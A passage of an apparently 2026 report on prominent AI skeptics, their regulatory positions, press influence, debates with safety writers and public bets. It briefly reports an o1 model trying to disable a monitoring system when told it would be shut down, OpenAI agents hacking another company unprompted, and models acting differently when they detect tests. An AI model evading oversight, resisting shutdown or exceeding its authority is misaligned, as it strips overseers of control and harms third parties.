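These writers also rely on liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused. Liability suits harms with an identifiable victim, such as a person whom a faulty program wrongly labels a criminal. A company that expects to pay will take more care, and judges don't need to predict the future. Liability is a much weaker deterrent against catastrophes whose damages would exceed everything the company owns, since it can't pay more than that, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. Someone who mainly fears present harms can therefore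 be content with liability, while safety writers usually want to stop a dangerous model before it causes harm.

Merchant objects to letting AI companies write the rules at all. In October 2026, Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Merchant called it "a bad joke" in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (2026). Most of the harms in his newsletter, such as a translator losing her income, could never meet that threshold.

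### Zitron and Weiss-Blatt

Zitron has no known program for AI safety. His complaints are mainly about investors being misled, circular deals and the market power of a few large firms, which are matters for financial and competition regulators. Remedies could include a standard definition of annualized revenue, or a requirement to report the cost of serving customers separately from the cost of training. Compulsory disclosure has already settled his dispute over Anthropic's revenue, mostly against him.

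Weiss-Blatt opposed SB 1047 and has treated such bills as products of the funding network she documents. The Center for AI Safety received money from Open Philanthropy, and its lobbying arm was one of the bill's sponsors. Weiss-Blatt is much clearer about which laws she opposes than about what should replace them.

### Approval before release in the Senate

On December 3, 2026, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organizations would evaluate the models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described the bill as a full licensing system that would in effect formalize what the Trump administration was already doing. The bill is too new for most of the skeptics to have commented on it, so the table uses their earlier statements.

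| Writer | Approval before release | Main reason or alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus | For; he has asked for it since 2023 | Companies release unreliable products and the public pays |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Probably against, since they oppose licensing | Capable models will spread anyway; they prefer resilience and transparency |
| Gebru | Sympathetic; she has made the drug comparison | Companies should have to prove that their products are safe |
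| Bender and Hanna | No known position | They want disclosure and accountability |
| Merchant | No known position | He opposes laws written by AI companies |
| Zitron | No known position | He concentrates on companies' finances |
| Weiss-Blatt | Probably against, since she opposed the milder SB 1047 | She thinks the safety movement exaggerates the danger |

Schiff combines reasons for regulating AI that the skeptics usually keep separate. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he wrote that he had heard about the "existential threat to humankind" for years. He also argued that Congress had let social media companies regulate themselves and should not repeat the mistake. Marcus could accept the argument about social media without accepting the one about existential threat.

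### Shared bills and different reasons

Marcus and safety writers have often supported the same measures. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed SB 1047 because they feared people could lose control of AI, a danger Marcus considers much less urgent. *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Hinton now also wants the government to approve AI systems as the FDA approves drugs.

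Organizations have formed similar alliances. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding standards, mandatory independent testing and the freedom for states to go further. The signatories included the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, and Consumer Reports and Common Cause, which work mostly on consumer protection and democracy. None of the three main bills before Congress in December would override stronger state laws.

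Merchant and safety advocates also opposed Anthropic's draft together. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. A tougher law against catastrophes would have satisfied Hashim but might still have done nothing for Merchant's translator.

The allies are most likely to disagree about what the tests should measure. Marcus would want to know how often a model invents facts. A safety writer would care more about whether it can help make a biological weapon, or behaves differently when it detects a test. A chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice once in every thousand conversations could pass the safety writer's test and fail Marcus's, while a reliable model that was very good at biology could do the opposite.

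They may also disagree about when to test. Checks before release protect the public from bad products, which is Marcus's main concern, but they don't cover a company that uses an unreleased model to build its successor. The SAFE AI Act, a draft House bill with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use as well. It would also let the government limit how fast companies increase their models' abilities. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills, but most of it would take 18 months to take effect. Its liability rules, which would make developers pay when their models do unintended harm to third parties, are close to what Gebru and Bender asked for in 2023.

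## How the newsletters reach readers and the press

These writers' influence depends on who reads them and who repeats what they write. Their mailing lists are fairly small, and most people who have come across their arguments probably did so in a magazine article or a television interview.

### Subscribers

Marcus probably has the most subscribers of the three, with something over 100,000, but that figure is rounded and has no firm date. Zitron's growth is better documented. His newsletter started with 300 readers, according to *The Man Calling Bullshit on the AI Boom* (Molloy, 2025). A Financial Times profile from September 2025, excerpted in *The tech blogger who doesn’t hold back* (Roush, 2025), reported more than 75,000 subscribers. Tommy Craggs's WIRED profile, first published that October, reported more than 80,000. Zitron's front page gives no newer total.

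The best available count for Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter comes from Sidestack, a directory of Substack newsletters. The entry has no date, but it uses the name *AI as Normal Technology*, so it must be from September 2025 or later.

| Newsletter | Writer | Free subscribers |
|---|---|---|
| *One Useful Thing* | Ethan Mollick, on using AI in work and education | Over 450,000 |
| *Understanding AI* | Timothy B. Lee | Over 270,000 |
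| *AI as Normal Technology* | Narayanan and Kapoor | Over 78,000 |
| *Interconnects AI* | Nathan Lambert, on how developers build models | Over 71,000 |
| *AI: A Guide for Thinking Humans* | Melanie Mitchell | Over 61,000 |

Lee, who found the mistakes in Zitron's revenue spreadsheet, has more than three times as many subscribers as Zitron. Mollick, who writes about how to use AI, has more than five times as many as Zitron.

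Subscriber counts also don't show how many people read the newsletters. The Financial Times wrote that more than 75,000 people "subscribe to and regularly read" Zitron's posts, but the size of his mailing list supports only the first claim. The difference matters because his posts can run to 13,000 words. Adding the three lists together would also overstate the total number of subscribers, because many people surely subscribe to more than one.

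Podcast audiences are even harder to measure. iHeartRadio, which owns Zitron's podcast *Better Offline*, told the Financial Times that the company reaches nine out of ten Americans every month, but wouldn't give listener numbers for the show. WIRED reported that the podcast had entered Spotify's top 20 for technology.

Even by generous estimates, the newsletters have small audiences compared with a post that spreads on social media. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger's post backing up Jacob Coxon's warning got 37 million views within two days. That figure counts some people many times, but the newsletters' audiences are still far smaller, so they need the press to reach the general public.

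### How a post becomes a quotation

The process typically starts with an event, such as a new model or a fall in share prices. Newsletter writers can respond the same day because they don't have to wait for an editor. Reporters covering the event want someone who disagrees with the company, and they can see from a new post what its writer will say. Once a reporter has quoted a skeptic, the next producer or opinion editor who needs one already knows a name.

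In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivaled the best American ones and, by its own account, had cost far less to train. NVIDIA lost almost $600 billion in value in one day. The same week, the public radio host Brooke Gladstone interviewed Zitron for On the Media's *Brooke Talks AI With Ed Zitron* (2025), introducing him as someone who had been warning for some time that the AI bubble would burst. She told him "I've been reading you" and later read a passage of his writing aloud. On the Media later reused part of the conversation in its weekly show.

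Gladstone began with the stock market but soon moved on to how graphics chips work, whether models had stopped improving, and Sam Altman's warnings to Congress. Zitron called the warnings "cynical, despicable marketing". When Gladstone said she thought models had been getting much better at catching their own false statements, he answered, "No, they haven't", then conceded that reasoning models had become slightly better. Zitron was a sensible guest on the bubble, but he had no special expertise in the limits of LLMs, and the program had no second guest to challenge him.

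Phrases can spread the same way. In *Why Deep Learning Hasn't Hit a Wall*, Lovely (2026) traces the idea that deep learning has "hit a wall" to an essay that Marcus published in the magazine *Nautilus* in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. The idea returned to the headlines in late 2024, when The Information, Bloomberg and Reuters reported that the leading companies were struggling to build better models. The reporters had their own sources and would probably have written much the same stories without Marcus, but he had given them a ready-made way to describe the problem.

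### After GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, disappointing many users who had expected a huge advance. Two days later, Marcus published a newsletter post calling the model overdue, overhyped and underwhelming. Within a week of the release, Cal Newport asked in *The New Yorker* whether AI might not get much better, and quoted Marcus. In early September, *The New York Times* published an opinion essay by Marcus. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also gained new readers during this period.

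Newport went back to Marcus a few months later for another *New Yorker* article, on why AI agents had not transformed people's lives in 2025. *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, a post on Newport's blog, summarizes the article. Altman had predicted that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year, and OpenAI's chief product officer had promised that ChatGPT would fill out paperwork and book hotel rooms. In one of Newport's examples, ChatGPT's agent spent 14 minutes failing to choose an option from a drop-down menu on a real estate website.

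Newport could see that failure for himself, but he needed Marcus to explain it. Marcus told him that companies were "building clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools" and that LLMs would never deliver what they had promised. Newport then wrote that Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI, "implicitly agreed", because Karpathy had complained of overprediction and expected a "Decade of the Agent" instead of a year.

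Karpathy was saying that working agents were about ten years away, while Marcus was saying that this kind of technology would never produce them. The difference matters a great deal to someone worried about AI risk, because ten years is not long to prepare. Reporters can easily miss it when they look for experts to confirm that a product has disappointed people, since both views fit the disappointment equally well.

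Newport's article also shows the limits of what a skeptic contributes. Newport acknowledged that agents had become impressively good at programming, and his article reported the failures of other agents separately from its quotation from Marcus. The quotation added a reason to expect those failures to continue.

### September 2026

On August 31, 2026, William Brangham interviewed "Gary Marcus of Marcus on AI" for PBS News Hour's *AI agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* about hundreds of OpenAI agents that had hacked into another company without being told to. Brangham had also interviewed Marcus in May 2023, on the day of Marcus's Senate testimony, for the program's *OpenAI CEO tells lawmakers AI regulation is needed*.

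Marcus was posting almost every day by then. On September 8, *OpenAI's Egregious Pattern of Misconduct* (Marcus, 2026) listed nine things he had learned about the company in a week. He was finishing another post, about the mathematician Terence Tao's fears for the future of mathematics, when Coxon's resignation thread appeared, so he added a second part about it. *Two dire warnings, one from Terence Tao* (Marcus, 2026) said that Coxon was exaggerating what AI was likely to do soon and saying too little about current harms. Marcus still found Coxon's account of the thinking inside OpenAI and Anthropic plausible and disconcerting.

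Television networks covered the warning immediately. Leeman's *Jacob Ward Stuns CNN Anchors with Blunt AI Warning* (2026) reports that on September 9 the journalist Jacob Ward unnerved two CNN anchors by talking about AI and bioweapons. PBS interviewed a *Wall Street Journal* reporter who had spoken to Coxon the day before, in a segment that OPB also carries. In CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026), Coxon compared the development of AI to *The Terminator*. Brothers's *Fear of an AI Apocalypse Escalates with Dire Warnings from Tech World* (2026) reports that by September 11, Fox's media critic Howard Kurtz was discussing how politicians and pundits had begun to echo such warnings.

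On September 14, ABC and NBC opened their evening news with the story. In *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, Bonilla (2026) accused both networks of "echoing hysterical fears" to help the AI industry capture its regulators. Bonilla writes for NewsBusters, a conservative site that looks for liberal bias in the press, so he is not a neutral judge. But he agreed that AI was the top story on all three networks.

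Marcus's doubts spread more slowly and mostly in writing. On September 10, Josh Marshall of Talking Points Memo pointed his readers to Marcus's post on Tao and Coxon and quoted its verdict on Coxon in full. Marshall mistakenly attributed Tao's warning to "a leading mathematician named Matteo Wong", the journalist who had interviewed Tao for *The Atlantic*. He was careful on the main point, taking Marcus to mean that Coxon was too alarmist about timing but that the danger was "not something to laugh off". He also thought that left-leaning critics who reflexively dismissed the warning were giving in too easily to their own assumptions.

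In a reply to Anderson Cooper published the same day, Marcus complained that some of Coxon's claims were speculative or outside his expertise, and that the media "too rarely distinguishes" such claims from what Coxon was in a position to know. This is a good complaint, and it applies equally to Zitron's explanations of LLMs in the DeepSeek interview.

Marcus was soon back on television, mainly to talk about regulation. PBS News interviewed him on September 29, the day technology executives met President Trump, and put his view that self-regulation is "not enough" in its headline. He appeared on Fox Business's *The Claman Countdown* on October 5, and Moriarty's headline for that interview was about deaths and the need for more regulation. Neither headline mentioned that he thinks human extinction very unlikely, so anyone who saw only the headlines would have taken him for another expert alarmed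 about AI.

Marcus had been writing two things that month, and television producers put the more alarming one in the headline. They did not need to distort his views, because he sincerely believes that AI is dangerous and needs regulating. Someone who doubts that AI will cause human extinction but supports strict laws can therefore end up strengthening the public's impression that everyone who understands AI is frightened.

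### Zitron's two jobs

Dan Luu, who checked Ed Zitron's predictions in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, calls Zitron the most widely cited AI skeptic he has seen. Profile writers have mostly attributed Zitron's popularity to his anger. The Financial Times described his "sneering manifestos" against "idiots" and "conmen", and noted that he was unusual among technology commentators, many of whom come from Silicon Valley's right wing and admire its billionaires.

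Craggs gave a further reason in a WIRED passage that Longreads reprints. He wrote that Zitron offers his audience "the seductive promise of some great comeuppance" for the industry, at a time when they see little justice of any kind. When *On the Media* asked Zitron how he could be so sure that a collapse was coming, he answered, "I feel it in my soul." Readers drawn by that promise may not care much whether he is right about Anthropic's costs.

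Craggs also asked about the conflict with Zitron's work as a publicist for AI companies, and whether his ranting had lost his firm any business. Zitron said it had not, according to the extracts in *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026). On a podcast with the marketing writer Guy Kawasaki, he said he keeps his own writing separate from his client work and takes only clients he respects.

Zitron criticizes the industry that pays him as a publicist. Craggs thought he rarely discusses this contradiction but doesn't hide it, which seems fair. Zitron calls himself "a PR person and writer" in *Where's Your Ed At*, and Scientific American disclosed his job when it published an opinion piece by him. He doesn't flatter the industry, which is the usual worry about publicists, but he could still go easy on particular clients. Readers can't check that without knowing who the clients are.

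His subscribers may have more influence on him than his clients do. He charges $70 a year for the premium newsletter, so if one in 20 of his 80,000 subscribers paid, they would bring in $280,000 a year. Many of them would presumably be unhappy to read that Anthropic's finances had improved. Other newsletter writers, including those who warn of disaster, also have a financial reason to write what their subscribers want to read.

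The blogger Nick Heer, whom Tsai also quotes, wants more criticism of AI companies in popular media but says there are "far more qualified, sober, and accurate options" than Zitron. He suspects that people remember Zitron's posts as milder than they are. Tsai's next extract fits that suspicion. In it, a commenter on the forum Hacker News defends Zitron by arguing that LLMs will become cheap commodities and that larger companies will absorb OpenAI and Anthropic, which many economists would find plausible. But Zitron has written that the industry isn't real and would "evaporate" without venture capital.

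### What the public thinks

In 2026 most Americans told pollsters they were worried about AI, so if the skeptics had set out to calm the public, they had failed. But the polls don't show that safety writers alone caused the worry, since people polled by the Seismic Foundation were more concerned about jobs and relationships than about extinction.

Skeptic newsletters may well have added to public worry about AI. Merchant writes about lost wages, Zitron about data centers and debt, and Marcus about unreliable AI systems with too much access. Someone who reads all three could easily become more hostile to AI and less afraid of superintelligence. A pollster who asks only whether people are "concerned about AI" would record the hostility but not the reduced fear of superintelligence.

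The timing of changes in public opinion doesn't suggest that the newsletters had a large effect in either direction. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI was 38% in late 2022, 52% in August 2023 and 50% in mid-2025. The big increase came in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when most of these newsletters were new or had few readers. Zitron gained most of his following over the next two years, while the share barely changed. The next sudden shift, in September 2026, followed Coxon's resignation.

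No study appears to have isolated the newsletters' influence on opinion. Doing so would be hard because people who subscribe to a skeptic usually have doubts already, and people who hear Marcus on television may not know he has a newsletter. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to read Coxon's thread, Marcus's reply, both or neither, and then ask how likely they think extinction is. That would measure the effect of a single article but miss any effect on the reporters and producers who decide what their audiences hear.

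Products may change more minds than articles do. One reader commented under Newport's post that they had generally agreed with him and had not been scared until they saw OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can run on a home computer.

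## Written exchanges with safety writers

Skeptics have also argued directly with people who take AI risk seriously, in public posts and replies that readers can now compare with later events. The longest of these arguments, between Marcus and Scott Alexander, began in June 2022. Alexander writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten* and later helped write AI 2027.

### Alexander and Marcus on lists of errors

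Marcus often published simple questions that the newest language model got wrong. In January 2020, he gave OpenAI's GPT-2 the start of a sentence about putting two trophies on a table and adding another. The model wrote that there were five. That August, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis tested GPT-3 the same way. In one of their stories, a thirsty person adds a teaspoon of grape juice to cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead."

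In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, Alexander described a cycle in which a company releases an impressive model, and somebody ("usually Gary Marcus") finds easy tasks that it fails and argues that they require true intelligence. A bigger model then does those tasks, and the critics look for slightly harder ones. Alexander gave Marcus's old prompts to a newer version of GPT-3. It correctly answered five to seven of the nine that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly he marked, and four and a half of the six that the original GPT-3 had failed.

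Marcus replied the next day in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* He agreed that a newer model was more likely to get any given example right. But he said that general weaknesses such as poor physical and social reasoning remained, and that he and Davis could still easily make the models fail.

His best objection came from Davis, who noticed that Alexander had retested only the prompts that the older models had failed. Suppose a model guesses at 100 questions and gets half of them right. If someone asks it the 50 failed questions again, it will get about 25 right without having improved. It would also get about 25 of the other 50 wrong, but nobody would see this without asking those again too. When Davis ran the full set of their GPT-3 questions, he found a much smaller improvement, and some answers had become worse.

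In his second post, *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (Astral Codex Ten), Alexander asked why Marcus expected the improvement to stop before models reached human level. GPT-2 had about 1 billion parameters, GPT-3 about 100 billion, and the human brain, by Alexander's admittedly "irresponsible" estimate, 100 trillion. GPT-2 was 100,000 times smaller than the brain and reasoned badly, while GPT-3 was 1,000 times smaller and reasoned noticeably better. Alexander thought this was a strange reason to conclude that a larger system would never reason well. He also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%. He argued that young children reason worse than adults but aren't missing a special part of the brain that does the reasoning.

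Nobody knows how to compare brains with neural networks by size, so the numbers are weak evidence, but the argument doesn't depend on them. A list of one model's failures doesn't show whether LLMs will never do a task or just can't do it yet. To make that distinction, Marcus had to name something that no larger model would manage, and he did so in his next reply, after Scott Aaronson asked for an example. Marcus said he would post a video admitting he was wrong if a future GPT-10 was just a bigger GPT-3 and could answer subtle questions about the characters in whole novels and films.

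In the same reply, Marcus, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, complained that Alexander had him saying that GPT's failures "prove" statistical AI is a dead end, when he had only called them evidence. Alexander changed the word. Marcus also gave his own odds on two of Alexander's forecasts and offered to bet on them:

| What AGI will require | Alexander | Marcus |
|---|---|---|
| Some kind of paradigm shift | 60% | 90% |
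| Symbol manipulation that people deliberately add | 34% | 80% |

Alexander and Marcus therefore both thought AGI would probably need a new paradigm, though readers of their posts could easily have missed that they agreed. Alexander reported the odds in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 228* and then ended the exchange, noting that Marcus had tweeted about him 23 times in six days.

Most of the errors soon disappeared, as Alexander had expected. By 2023, GPT-4 answered Marcus's old prompts correctly. In February 2025, Benjamin Todd's *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* made a similar complaint about a newer list from Marcus. Marcus had tested the free version of GPT-4o, and Todd found that reasoning models no longer made most of the mistakes. Marcus had a good excuse for trying so few examples on GPT-3 in 2020, because OpenAI had promised him access and never followed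 up, but by 2025 the public could buy access to better models.

Marcus and Alexander argued again in July 2025, after Alexander won a bet with one of his readers that image generators would learn to draw scenes such as a fox wearing lipstick in an astronaut's arms. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but denied that this showed any general ability, since the prompts had been public for three years and could have been in the training data. He asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads, and it failed four times in a row. Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

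Alexander answered in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390* that GPT-4o also succeeded on new prompts of about the same difficulty. In an earlier post on the same blog, *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, he had published a harder prompt that the model failed. So the two men agreed on nearly all the facts. The model could draw unfamiliar scenes with a few parts, which memorizing prompts can't explain, but it got crowded scenes wrong.

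Alexander compared this to a person who hears a long instruction once and forgets some of it, though he admitted he couldn't prove the comparison was right. Marcus thought it showed that the model had no real grasp of how parts make up a whole. They could test this by writing new prompts for each new model and recording how many parts a scene can have before the model fails. If the number keeps rising, the limit is capacity, as Alexander believes. If it stays about the same while models improve in other ways, Marcus is probably right.

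Marcus's lists were therefore good evidence that models were unreliable at the time, but poor evidence of a permanent limit. His claim about a paradigm shift held up better. One example he gave in 2022 was a system in which an LLM is only one component, alongside a memory that it can read and write. This fairly describes a coding agent in 2026. Alexander's 60% estimate looks good for the same reason.

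Alexander also saw that Marcus would struggle to get credit for being right. According to an archive of his posts, Alexander wrote that if people predicted 50 enormous advances and only one happened, the public would remember that one and laugh at Marcus for doubting it.

### Newton's two camps

Casey Newton wrote *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, a December 2024 column in Platformer, after a conference in Berkeley where he met many people who work on AI or study it. He thought they were mostly worried that AI was "real and dangerous", while the critics he read online believed it was "fake and sucks". Benjamin Riley objected that Newton had misdescribed who the skeptics were, and others criticized the division itself.

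Newton cited ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users and the industry's plans to spend a quarter of a trillion dollars on infrastructure the following year as evidence that AI was real. He also listed AI's achievements in 2024, such as detecting tuberculosis from a patient's voice. To show that AI was dangerous, he quoted Amazon's chief security officer, who said that hacking attempts against the company had risen from about 100 million a day to 750 million in six or seven months. OpenAI had also reported that, in outside tests by Apollo Research, its o1 model sometimes tried to disable a monitoring system when it was led to believe it would be shut down. Newton accused skeptics of "staring at the floor of AI's current abilities" while the people building it extended what it could do.

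That was his best point, because a critic who collects only failures will be slow to notice progress. His evidence that AI is real was weaker. Users and spending show that people want a product, but not that it is on the way to superintelligence. The Amazon figures don't show how much of the increase AI caused. If AI did cause most of it, that would also support Marcus's case, since flooding a company with hacking attempts takes cheap automation more than great intelligence.

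Marcus replied the next day that Newton had made the familiar mistake of thinking a stupid AI can't be dangerous. He said someone could doubt that scaling leads to AGI, doubt the business model, and still believe LLMs are powerful enough to do harm. He also complained that Newton kept switching between AI and generative AI. Some of the successes on Newton's list may have come from specialized systems, so they were weak evidence on whether chatbots were the right way to build AGI.

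In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, the political communication scholar David Karpf distinguished two ways for a new technology to go wrong. It can work as promised and have terrible effects, or it can fail to work and spread through important institutions anyway. His example of the second was ShotSpotter, a system of microphones meant to tell police where somebody has fired a gun. *The New York Times* covered it in 2012 mainly as a question of privacy, and in 2024 reported an audit which found that it wasted New York officers' time. According to Karpf, police forces had spent millions on a tool that never became accurate enough, partly because journalists had believed the sales pitch.

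Karpf's distinction explains why many skeptics didn't recognize themselves in Newton's description. They think AI is dangerous because institutions will rely on it before it works. But the dangers of AI that works badly and AI that works well require different evidence. Measuring the error rate will expose a bad gunshot detector, but a low error rate won't reassure somebody worried about a system that hacks very well.

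Karpf conceded that GPT-4 was far more capable than its predecessors and that skeptics could be slow to admit progress. He asked why skeptics should get less leeway than the optimists, who had also made plenty of bad predictions. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton had said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would replace them within five years. Karpf thought people should judge a prediction more harshly when its author has the power and money to act on it. That is a sensible rule for deciding whom to hold to account, but it doesn't help show which forecast is more likely to be true.

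The technology writer Edward Ongweso Jr. was the angriest of the three. In *The phony comforts of the AI industry's useful idiots* (2024), he called Newton's framework "at best useless" because it ignored the companies' finances and the harm they were already doing. He wanted Newton to ask why companies offer particular products and how those products fit into their business. This is a fair criticism of Newton's reporting, although a technology can lose money and still be dangerous.

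Newton responded in a second Platformer column, *What I learned from the “AI is fake and sucks” debate*. According to Karpf, Newton still thought his description was fair. Marcus, in *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, answered that few skeptics would deny the rapid gains of 2020 to 2022. He claimed that later gains were smaller, and pointed out that Google's new Gemini model had scored 35.1 on a test where the previous version scored 34.3. He also admitted that he had been wrong about how soon models would solve Winograd schemas, which they did earlier than he expected. These are sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", in which a reader needs common sense to know what "it" is.

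Karpf had given Marcus a point because GPT-5 was late and OpenAI was promoting o1 instead. GPT-5 disappointed people when it arrived, but the reasoning models that followed o1 kept improving quickly. Anyone who concluded from the delay that AI progress as a whole had slowed, and not just one method, would have been badly surprised by AI's results in mathematics in 2026.

That year's events also made it harder to separate Newton's two camps. The OpenAI agents that hacked into another company without instructions were both capable and unreliable. On September 10, soon after Coxon's resignation, Newton (2026) wrote in *The AI safety vibe shift* that AI companies were "flawed messengers" about existential risk, because people could reasonably accuse them of marketing, shifting blame or trying to capture regulators. Skeptics had been making those accusations for years. Newton, who disclosed that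 his fiancé works at Anthropic, still thought people should take the warnings seriously.

### AI 2027 and normal technology

In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay on normal technology, and a team led by Daniel Kokotajlo published AI 2027. AI 2027 describes a scenario in which an AI company automates its own research and builds a superintelligence by the end of 2027. People who followed AI began to treat the two documents as competing accounts of the future.

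The AI 2027 team answered the essay that summer in "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology". Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that AI spreads slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. The team replied that doctors and lawyers were already using chatbots at work without institutional approval. This is a good objection to a theory that relies on institutions to slow adoption, although a doctor can consult a chatbot without changing how the hospital works. The AI 2027 scenario doesn't require hospitals to adopt AI, only that AI spread within one company until it is powerful enough to affect everyone else.

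Many readers wanted a compromise between the two views. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that there is no obvious middle ground, because the two sides disagree about how technological change works, not just how fast it happens. If one side expects AI to transform society in 2027 and the other in 2055, neither theory gives any reason to expect a transformation in 2041, the average. Each side also interprets new evidence through its own theory. When a model does very well on a test, the AI 2027 team sees a step toward automated research, while Narayanan and Kapoor see another product that organizations will take years to learn to use.

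Both sides nevertheless found a good deal to agree on. In November 2025, *Asterisk* published a joint statement in which they used the term "strong AGI" for AI roughly as capable and versatile as the systems in AI 2027. They agreed that:

- until strong AGI exists, AI will be a normal technology
- strong AGI, if companies built and deployed it soon, would not be a normal technology
- models will soon reach top scores on most existing benchmarks
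- AI may still regularly fail at everyday human tasks, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade
- AI will matter at least as much as the internet
- nobody has solved the alignment problem
- AI must not make important decisions or control critical systems
- transparency, audits and incident reporting are worthwhile
- governments need the expertise to follow what the industry is doing
- the spread of AI through the economy is generally good
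- a secret intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself without outsiders knowing, would be bad, and governments should watch for one

In the first two points, the AI 2027 team conceded that Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits today's AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that it would stop fitting if a sufficiently capable system came soon. A reader can therefore find AI 2027 frightening and still agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about today's AI. Anyone reassured by Narayanan and Kapoor's essay has to consider how sure they are that strong AGI is far away.

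The two sides still disagree about how a more capable system would come to affect the world. The AI 2027 team thinks automated research could produce systems that could find their own ways around the obstacles, so a jump in capability would soon bring a jump in power. Narayanan and Kapoor think the obstacles would slow even a very capable system, and that people could withhold power from it.

Later events have supported each side on different points. Models quickly reached the top of many benchmarks. But in July 2026, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote in Kapoor's research test, which fits the expectation that models would keep failing at some things people can do. The two sides' agreement about secrecy also matters more in practice now, because the FRONTIER Act's reporting rules would cover models that companies use only internally, and an intelligence explosion would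 probably begin with such models.

### Mowshowitz on GPT-5

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long weekly surveys of AI news, has answered skeptics many times. One of his most useful replies was about the disappointment over GPT-5 in August 2025. Marcus was among the many who criticized the model, and some people went further and concluded that AGI was no longer coming soon.

In "GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment", Mowshowitz conceded to critics that OpenAI had botched the launch and raised expectations too high, and that the improvement over its previous models was much smaller than the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But he thought people were overreacting to one release, as they had that January, when NVIDIA's shares fell sharply in response to DeepSeek's cheap model.

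People's impressions of GPT-5 depended on which model they compared it with. OpenAI had released several models since GPT-4, including the reasoning models o1 and o3, so by August users had already seen most of the progress. The research group METR estimates the length of software tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Its estimates were about 5 minutes for GPT-4, an hour and a half for o3, and 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. GPT-5's estimate was only about one and a half times o3's, but 27 times GPT-4's. Task length had therefore doubled about every six months over the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

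Marcus could reply that these were software tasks, whose results a computer can check, and that the gains came from new training methods as well as scaling. Both points are reasonable, and his narrower claim that GPT-5 was not close to AGI was correct. But they give no reason to expect a long pause. In November 2026, fifteen months after GPT-5's release convinced many people that progress was stalling, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

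## Public bets

People could read GPT-5's disappointing release in opposite ways partly because few had said beforehand what would change their minds. Making a bet requires both sides to do this. A useful bet has a date, resolution criteria (conditions, fixed in advance, that decide who won), a judge both sides accept, and stakes high enough that losing hurts.

A bet from August 2026 has unusually clear criteria. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 on AI-driven growth, and the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against it. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if American output per person, adjusted for inflation, grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033, measured from its previous peak. Measuring from the peak means that an ordinary recovery from a recession isn't enough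 to win. If output fell from 100 to 80 and then recovered to 95, it would have grown by 19% but would still be below its peak, so MacAskill's side would not win.

Odds also reveal something about what people believe. Someone who stakes S to win W will break even on average if their chance of winning is

S ÷ (S + W)

Moll and Ho stake $240,000 to win $60,000, so they should want to be at least 80% sure that growth won't explode. MacAskill's side needs only a 20% chance that it will, so they can sensibly make the bet even if they think they will probably lose.

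People also bet for reasons other than profit. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes a bet of $5,000 against $25,000 that the market will crash by the end of 2026. The person betting on a crash, an activist named Remmelt, would break even on average if the chance of one were about 17%. He treats the bet as a hedge because he would use the winnings to organize resistance to AI companies while they were weak. Since the money would be more useful to him after a crash, he could reasonably accept worse odds than someone betting only for profit.

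### Marcus and Brundage

On December 30, 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October. Their article, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, lists ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

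Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning (20,000 ÷ 22,000) to break even, while Marcus needs only 9%. The two rightly warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds, because someone 99% sure of winning would also accept those odds.

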